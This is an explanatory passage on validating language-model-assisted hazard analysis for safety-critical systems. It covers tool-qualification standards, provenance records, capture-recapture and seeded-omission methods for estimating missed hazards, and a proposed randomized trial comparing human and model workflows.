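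A model that drafts a HARA could clearly introduce an error by leaving out a hazard, so its level depends on how likely someone is to detect the omission. Reviewers are worst at noticing omissions, yet a company could still argue that detection is very likely because an expert reads every draft, and put the model at level 1 with no qualification. If the company instead admits that a review may well miss an omission, the model ends up at level 2 or 3. Someone then has to validate it without a complete list of hazards to check it against.

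IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in industry, and its Part 3 deals with software. The edition in force, IEC (2010), sets requirements for support tools such as design tools, language translators and debuggers. The series sorts such tools by their effect on the program that finally runs:

- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can become part of the program.
- T2 tools, such as test software, can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one in the program.
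- T1 tools contribute nothing to the program. Text editors are an example, and so are requirements tools that don't generate code.

A model that drafts hazard descriptions looks like a T1 tool, the class with the lightest requirements, although one could argue for a higher class because safety requirements contribute to the program indirectly. The classes suit compilers better than hazard analysis, because a faulty compiler can corrupt a safety function, while a missed hazard can mean that nobody writes the function.

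A third edition is close to publication. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on Part 3, which gains new tool requirements in Annex H. In the voting draft that IEC circulated in 2025, the annex's headings cover classifying a tool "in the usage context", assessing it in the user's environment and operating it. The new edition may therefore put more emphasis on how people use a tool. But the draft, which was still subject to change, left AI and human factors to external guidance.

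More specific rules may come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI. Part 1's requirements will cover the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page about Part 1 from the German standards body DIN. Siddique cites a 2026 committee draft of Part 1 with an Annex C on AI-based software tools, though his reference list gives the document a different title.

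In late May 2026, *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) listed all three parts of the specification as in progress. Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee involved but was giving his own opinions. The comment period for the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, had closed on 11 April (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*). An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), also covers AI that helps to design safety functions. It describes risks and available methods but doesn't set requirements, so an assessor can't fail a company for departing from it.

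### Should companies qualify the workflow too?

Siddique argues that better rules for tools would still miss the main danger, which is that a plausible but incomplete hazard list may make its reviewer less likely to find what is missing. He says the existing standards and the draft annex both treat an AI's output as either correct or incorrect and focus on whether people can catch the errors, so such a list doesn't count as a malfunction. He also criticises them for assuming a single way of working, in which the AI generates and a person reviews. He therefore wants standards to qualify the workflow, by classifying how people and AI work together and requiring more documentation for riskier arrangements.

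Until then, he suggests that assessors ask which arrangement was used for each activity. If it was model-first, he suggests they ask for evidence that the model is capable enough on comparable tasks. He also suggests they trace where the safety claims came from, which he calls their epistemic provenance.

Asking about the arrangement is useful and takes little effort. Asking for evidence of capability is also reasonable, but Siddique's numerical threshold is too unreliable to settle the question of capability.

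Siddique's test for provenance needs a correction. He warns that if most failure modes come from the AI and people only edited them, the AI's ability limits the quality of the analysis. That is fair when people only edited, but simply counting rows would mislead an assessor. An engineer might frame the braking analysis, write 30 entries for the dangerous commands, have the model draft 120 for the others and decide on each one. The model would have written 80% of the rows in an analysis the engineer directed. A reviewer could also retype a model's list and appear to have written all of it.

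The best reply to Siddique is that safety standards already cover more than the tool. ISO 26262 requires an independent review of the HARA and, at stricter integrity levels, an audit of the safety process and an assessment of the safety achieved. For Part 1 of the new IEC 61508, IEC announces more detailed competence requirements and new requirements for the independence of those who carry out safety assurance. An auditor with access to the safety plan can already ask who drew the control structure and when the experts first saw the model's output. Even the tool rules in ISO 26262 take the surrounding process into account when addressing whether errors would be detected.

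This reply is right about auditors' powers, but auditors compare the work with a plan, and that comparison doesn't show whether the plan was good. If the plan is for the model to draft and a qualified engineer to review, and the records confirm that this happened, the company passes.

In car projects, the amount of auditing that ISO 26262 requires depends on the ASILs in the HARA. If a model wrongly rates hazards as QM, as models in the SAFARI test did, and a reviewer accepts the ratings, the error can reduce the auditing of the model's own work.

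Full qualification of workflows looks premature, because a certificate needs a pass mark and the experiments on the order of work don't support one. A smaller change would bring much of the benefit, probably without a new kind of certificate. The safety plan could name the arrangement for each step and explain why it was chosen, and the team could keep records that let an auditor check the claim.

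### What a provenance record has to contain

A provenance record has to let someone outside the team tell direction from review. Belliardi lists log and audit support, and records of rationale, among the standards that AI in manufacturing still lacks, so companies will have to design their own for now. A useful record would contain:

- dated copies of the system description, the losses, the boundary and the control structure, with the name of whoever wrote each one and a note of whether it existed before the first prompt
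- the model's name, version and settings, every prompt and source document, and the unedited output
- the time at which each person first saw the model's output for a step, and what that person had written by then
- the history of every entry, including who or what proposed it, who changed or accepted it, and who deleted it and why
- the contexts and types of unsafe control action that someone considered and ruled out, with the reasons
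- the evidence for each rating and for each number in a requirement
- the hours planned and spent on each step, and the name of anyone who cut them
- the people who took part in each step, their relevant experience, and who approved the step.

Evans already asks licensed engineers for some of this, including data inputs and outputs and enough document control to prove oversight. The unedited output matters because nobody can count on recreating the draft later. Tools could collect much of the list automatically, and Tetteh and colleagues' tool already stores engineers' reasons for overriding its checks on a report.

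The order of events and the exclusions best distinguish the two ways of working. The next table shows how two records for the van's brake command might differ, even if both teams produced the same 16 rows.

| Part of the record | Expert direction | Output review |
|---|---|---|
| Control structure | Engineer's drawing, dated two days before the first prompt | Model's drawing, accepted with one label changed |
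| First list of contexts | Engineer's list of 12, saved at 10:40, with the model's list opened at 11:15 | Model's list of 15, opened at 10:40, with nothing saved before it |
| Row about a parked car | Deleted by the engineer, who gives a reason | Missing from the final table, with no trace of who removed it |
| Trailers | Ruled out because this version has no tow bar | No mention |
| Final approval | Step by step over four days | All rows within six minutes |

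If the company later sells the van with a tow bar, it can use the note left by the engineer in the middle column to find which decision to reopen. The team in the right-hand column left no such note.

Such a record can still mislead. An engineer might read the model's answer in another window and then save an "independent" list. A file may also stay open for an hour while the engineer is away from the desk. Detailed time logs can feel like surveillance, and engineers who expect a manager to judge them by the log will learn to make it look good.

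A log of hurried approvals would be damaging evidence in court, which gives companies another reason to be reluctant to keep review records. A licensed engineer in North Carolina has the opposite incentive, because they must prove responsible charge and can hardly do so without records. A manufacturer whose engineers don't seal their work may decide that it is safer to record less. Customers and assessors can counter this by refusing to accept an analysis without the review record.

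An assessor can also test the record by questioning the person who signed it. The assessor might pick five entries and five exclusions and ask the signatory to explain each without consulting the model. An engineer who directed the work will get some details wrong but should be able to explain, for example, why the analysis leaves out trailers. An engineer who only reviewed the draft may explain the entries well enough but realize during the conversation that nobody had deliberately excluded anything.

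## How can a team measure what its arrangement missed?

No complete list of hazards exists, so evaluators usually score an analysis against a list written by experts. This method treats the experts' omissions as correct, so a model that finds a hazard they missed may lose a point for a false entry. Any benchmark that uses expert workshops as its reference has this problem, including the one by Wu and colleagues.

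*Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) found many such omissions in finished work. The study took 58 test scenarios from an Italian company's information-security risk analyses, which experts had written and clients had accepted. Language models and two human experts analysed the scenarios again, and three senior reviewers could extend the reference list when an answer contained a genuine risk missing from the list. Answers from GPT-3.5 with access to relevant documents led to extensions in 67% of scenario assessments, and answers from plain GPT-4 did so in 26%. Answers from the two human experts, who had only three and five years of experience, led to none.

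The researchers also trained one version of GPT-3.5 on the company's own analyses. It agreed with the reference more than any other model, but it never added anything to the list. It may have learned to reproduce the company's analyses, including their omissions. A team that chose its model by agreement with the reference would have picked this one.

Cameron, Mannan and colleagues warn in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (2017) that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a 2016 mailing list post, Ladkin finds it odd to call completeness impossible, because any decent method comes with an informal test of relative completeness. For example, a HAZOP team can check that it applied every guide word to every node. That check takes little effort and is worth doing first, but it can't find a hazard that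 lies outside the nodes.

### Removing hazards from a draft

A team can test its reviewers by having someone else remove known hazards from a model's draft and counting how many the reviewers restore. If they restore four out of ten, their chance of finding a hazard missing from a draft is roughly 40%. Siddique calculates this chance from parameters nobody has measured.

The method adapts an idea from software testing. In 1972, Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program before testing it (described in Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*). The share of planted defects that testers find indicates the share of real defects they have found.

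The same calculation works for omissions. Suppose the reviewers who restored four of the ten removed hazards also add six genuine hazards that nobody had removed. If they found 40% of the draft's original omissions too, the draft originally lacked 15 hazards and nine are still missing.

That estimate is probably too low. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Removed hazards have a similar problem. The model listed them itself, so many will be familiar to reviewers too. If reviewers find only 20% of the hazards that models tend to overlook, the six additions imply 30 original omissions instead of 15. A team can make the test harder by using hazards that the model missed, taken from an old incident or another team's analysis.

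Whoever removes a hazard for the test also has to remove anything else in the analysis that points to it. If the row about the vehicle behind is gone but a safety constraint still mentions rear-end collisions, reviewers can work out what is missing. The team should run the test on a copy and keep a list of the removed hazards, so that nobody uses the altered draft as the real analysis.

The restoration rate alone doesn't show whether the draft did any harm, since the missing hazards may be hard to find. To find out, the team needs other engineers to analyse the same system for the same number of hours without the draft. If they find seven of the ten hazards and the reviewers restore four, the reviewers appear to have missed three more because they worked from the draft.

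Ten hazards are too few for a firm conclusion, however. Restoring four of them is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 74%. Restoring 40 out of 100 hazards collected over many reviews would narrow that range to about 30% to 50%. Reviewers who expect a test may also search harder than usual.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two independent lists of hazards to estimate how many hazards exist. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

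Suppose experts list 40 hazards for the braking system and a model, working separately, lists 35, with 28 hazards appearing on both lists. The experts found 28 of the model's 35 hazards, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all hazards, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two list lengths divided by the number of shared hazards, which here is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50.

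| | On the model's list | Not on the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| On the experts' list | 28 | 12 |
| Not on the experts' list | 7 | Unknown, estimated at 12 × 7 / 28 = 3 |

The merged list contains 28 + 12 + 7 = 47 hazards, which leaves about three that neither side found. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the true number could be anywhere from zero to about seven because of chance.

The estimate also depends on which entries count as the same hazard. If a stricter analyst accepts only 24 of the 28 matches, the estimated total rises to 58 and the number of unseen hazards to seven. False entries can inflate the estimate. If five of the seven hazards that only the model listed are not real, the estimated total falls to 43 and the number of unseen hazards to about one. A team should therefore remove false entries and agree on rules for matching before it calculates the estimate.

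Shared blind spots are a more serious problem because they don't change the counts. Suppose the system really has 60 hazards, but neither side can find ten of them because they depend on a fact missing from the description both sides received. If the experts find 80% of the other 50 and the model independently finds 70%, their lists will again contain 40 and 35 hazards, with 28 in common. The estimate will again be 50, but 13 hazards will be missing instead of three.

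Hazards that are easy for everyone to find also make the estimate too low, because they increase the overlap between the lists. If the experts and the model are good at finding different kinds of hazard, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. But an estimate that is too low seems more likely when both work from the same documents and the model was trained on the same safety literature the experts learned from.

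The method fails once either side has seen the other's list. Suppose a reviewer receives the model's 35 hazards, keeps them all and adds five. The lists now contain 35 and 40 hazards, with 35 in common, so the formula estimates a total of 40, which implies that nothing is missing. The result would imply the same if the reviewer had added one hazard or none.

A team that normally works model-first can still use capture-recapture on a sample. An engineer who hasn't seen the model's draft could analyse three of the system's 38 commands, and the team could compare the engineer's entries with the model's. In human-first work, the team can run the model in a new session that doesn't contain the expert's list.

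### How accurate have such estimates been?

The UK Ministry of Defence had a chance to try the method on real hazard analyses when two contractors competed to supply equipment for a land vehicle. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports that both contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and spent nearly the same number of hours on related safety tasks. Independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end. The second auditor didn't know the first one's results.

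| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Shared hazards | 22 | 35 |
| Distinct hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The final estimate put the total at about 47 hazards, of which each contractor had found 85% to 88%. Caseley and colleagues think the improvement may reflect a maturing process. But 47 is lower than the 56 distinct hazards that the contractors had already listed halfway through. The contractors may have merged or dropped entries as their designs changed, and the second auditor may have matched entries more generously. Both contractors also used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they may have missed the same hazards. Nobody knew the true total, so neither estimate could be checked against it.

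The comparison was still useful because it showed that one contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other had missed inadequate ventilation. The ministry told the winner about some of its potential omissions. A team that compares an expert's list with a model's also learns of potential omissions, even if it ignores the estimated total.

Most entries were easy to match, but matching was hard where the contractors had divided the hazards differently. One listed "human error", while the other had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications. The same difficulty will arise when a model splits one hazard into many rows.

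Software inspection provides better evidence of accuracy because researchers can use documents whose defects they already know. Briand and colleagues tested several capture-recapture formulas on requirements documents that professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low, and no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the typical error of the best formulas was 5% to 16%.

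Padberg, in *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, applied a common formula for estimating the total number of defects to 16 inspections from the same series of experiments, each with six to eight reviewers. Fourteen estimates were too low, by up to 67%, and two were exactly right. In the worst case, the reviewers found six of the document's 18 defects. The formula estimated a total of six, so a manager relying on it would have concluded that no defects were left. The accurate estimates came from inspections in which the reviewers had already found nearly all the defects.

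Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise attribute underestimation to assumptions that software work doesn't fully meet. Briand's group tried to correct its estimates using the errors seen in earlier inspections, but *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) reports that this approach has theoretical limits, which the data confirmed.

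A hazard team will often have only two lists, one from its experts and one from the model. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated code inspections to study this case. The best formula was a small-sample version by Chapman, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. For the braking example it gives 41 × 36 / 29 − 1 = 49.9. In the simulation, using this formula to decide whether to inspect a document again led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting one twice.

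That result doesn't contradict the minimum of four inspectors, because even a poor estimate of the total can help a team decide whether to look again. Since the estimates tend to be too low, a high one is a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is a weak reason to stop. Adding lists from other experts should help. Four runs of the same model don't count as four independent inspectors, since they are likely to share many blind spots.

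Even in software, experience with capture-recapture outside research is limited. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most studies evaluated the formulas and that reports of practical use were lacking.

### Comparing the analysis with later incidents

Incidents can reveal hazards that neither the experts nor the model thought of. Suokas, whose work Caseley and colleagues summarise, defined a method's validity as the share of hazards in accident reports that the method had also identified, and measured 71% for HAZOP.

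Waiting for accidents to reveal missed hazards is slow, and by the time one happens, the team will probably be using another model and another way of working. Padberg suggests adding defects found in later development and use to those found in an inspection to approximate the true total, and mentions the argument that defects which never appear in use can be ignored. Ignoring them may be acceptable for ordinary software, but in safety work a hazard that has caused no accident for five years may still kill someone later.

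Incident records are also a biased sample, because people report crashes more reliably than brakes that released early on an empty road. Near-miss reports and warranty claims can fill some of the gaps if the company collects them and shares them with the safety team.

Successful safeguards add another bias by keeping identified hazards out of the incident records. Suppose an analysis finds 80 of a system's 100 hazards, and safeguards prevent 72 of those 80 from ever causing an incident. If the other eight and all 20 missed hazards do cause incidents, the records will contain 28 hazards, and the analysis will have found eight of them. Its validity would be 29%, although it found 80% of the hazards. A low score may therefore result from good safeguards, not only from a poor search.

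A team could avoid the delay by analysing an old system and comparing the result with its known accidents. With a language model, this comparison can mislead because the training data may include the accident reports. The *STPA Handbook* includes the story of the rental cars on the ferry, so a current model's warning about ferries may only repeat that story. A fair test needs incidents that became public after the model's training data ended, and engineers who haven't heard of them.

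### A trial that would compare the arrangements

None of these measurements alone shows which arrangement finds the most hazards. For that, researchers would have to assign engineers at random to different ways of working on the same systems. Siddique calls for controlled studies of this kind. A workable design could have four groups:

- Unaided engineers use the system documents and ordinary reference works, but no model.
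- Model-first engineers receive a finished draft and review it.
- Human-first engineers save their own analysis, and only then does the software give them access to the model.
- Directing engineers set the losses, the control structure and the questions, and decide each step before the software opens the next.

Every engineer would analyse the same two systems, one familiar and one new, with eight hours for each. Those hours would include writing prompts and reading the model's output, so that no group gets extra expert time. All three aided groups would use the same version of the model. The model-first group would need several different drafts for each system, because one unusually good or bad draft could decide the result.

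Random assignment keeps the best engineers from ending up in one group by choice, but the groups also have to be large enough to even out individual differences. Experience alone doesn't predict who will do well. In one of Suokas's studies, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards.

The smaller the difference a trial needs to detect, the more engineers it needs. Suppose engineers in the same group typically differ from their group's average by about 12 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, the trial needs about 24 engineers per group, or 96 across all four groups, for a total of 1,536 hours of expert work. Detecting a 22-point difference, as in Siddique's example, would take only about six engineers per group, so a small pilot could test a claim of that size. Detecting a 5-point difference would take more than 90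 per group.

Someone outside the judging panel would then put all entries into the same format and shuffle them, since phrasing can reveal that a model wrote an entry. Judges would decide which entries are real hazards and how severe they are, without knowing who or what wrote them. The judges should also guess the source of each entry. If they guess much better than chance, the sources were not hidden well enough.

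At least two judges should rate every entry separately before they discuss it. In the defence project, the two contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of their 35 shared hazards. For two hazards, one contractor chose negligible and the other catastrophic. Some of the differences were justified, for example because one design had more toxic materials, but judges of a single design may also disagree.

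The reference list would combine the hazards the judges confirm from all four groups, hazards from recent incidents, and hazards from a separate expert panel. It would still lack any hazard that everyone missed, so it would overstate each group's coverage. But it would be fairer for comparing the groups than a list written by one of them.

| Outcome | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severe hazards found | Share of the severe hazards on the reference list that each engineer's final analysis contains | This should be the main result, because total coverage ignores severity |
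| False entries | Entries in the final analysis that the judges reject | A group could otherwise do well by listing everything |
| Time | Hours spent on framing, searching and checking, and any hours left unused | Reviewers may stop early because a draft looks complete |
| Own additions | Confirmed hazards that the engineer wrote before the model had suggested them | A good model can hide the fact that people have stopped searching |
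| Wrong deletions | Genuine hazards that the engineer removed from the model's output | Each one is a hazard that the model had found and the engineer lost |

The researchers should publish the main outcome measure and the rules for matching entries before the trial starts. Otherwise they could later choose whichever measure favours the arrangement they expected to do better.

An eight-hour trial can't reproduce a deadline or the way reviewers gradually start approving output in bulk, and volunteers who know that researchers are watching will probably work more carefully than usual. A company can look for such changes on its own projects. An engineer who hasn't seen the model's output could analyse the same small share of the commands on each project, and the team could count the severe hazards that the engineer found and its normal process missed. If that number rises from project to project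 while the model and the type of product stay the same, the reviewers are probably searching less.
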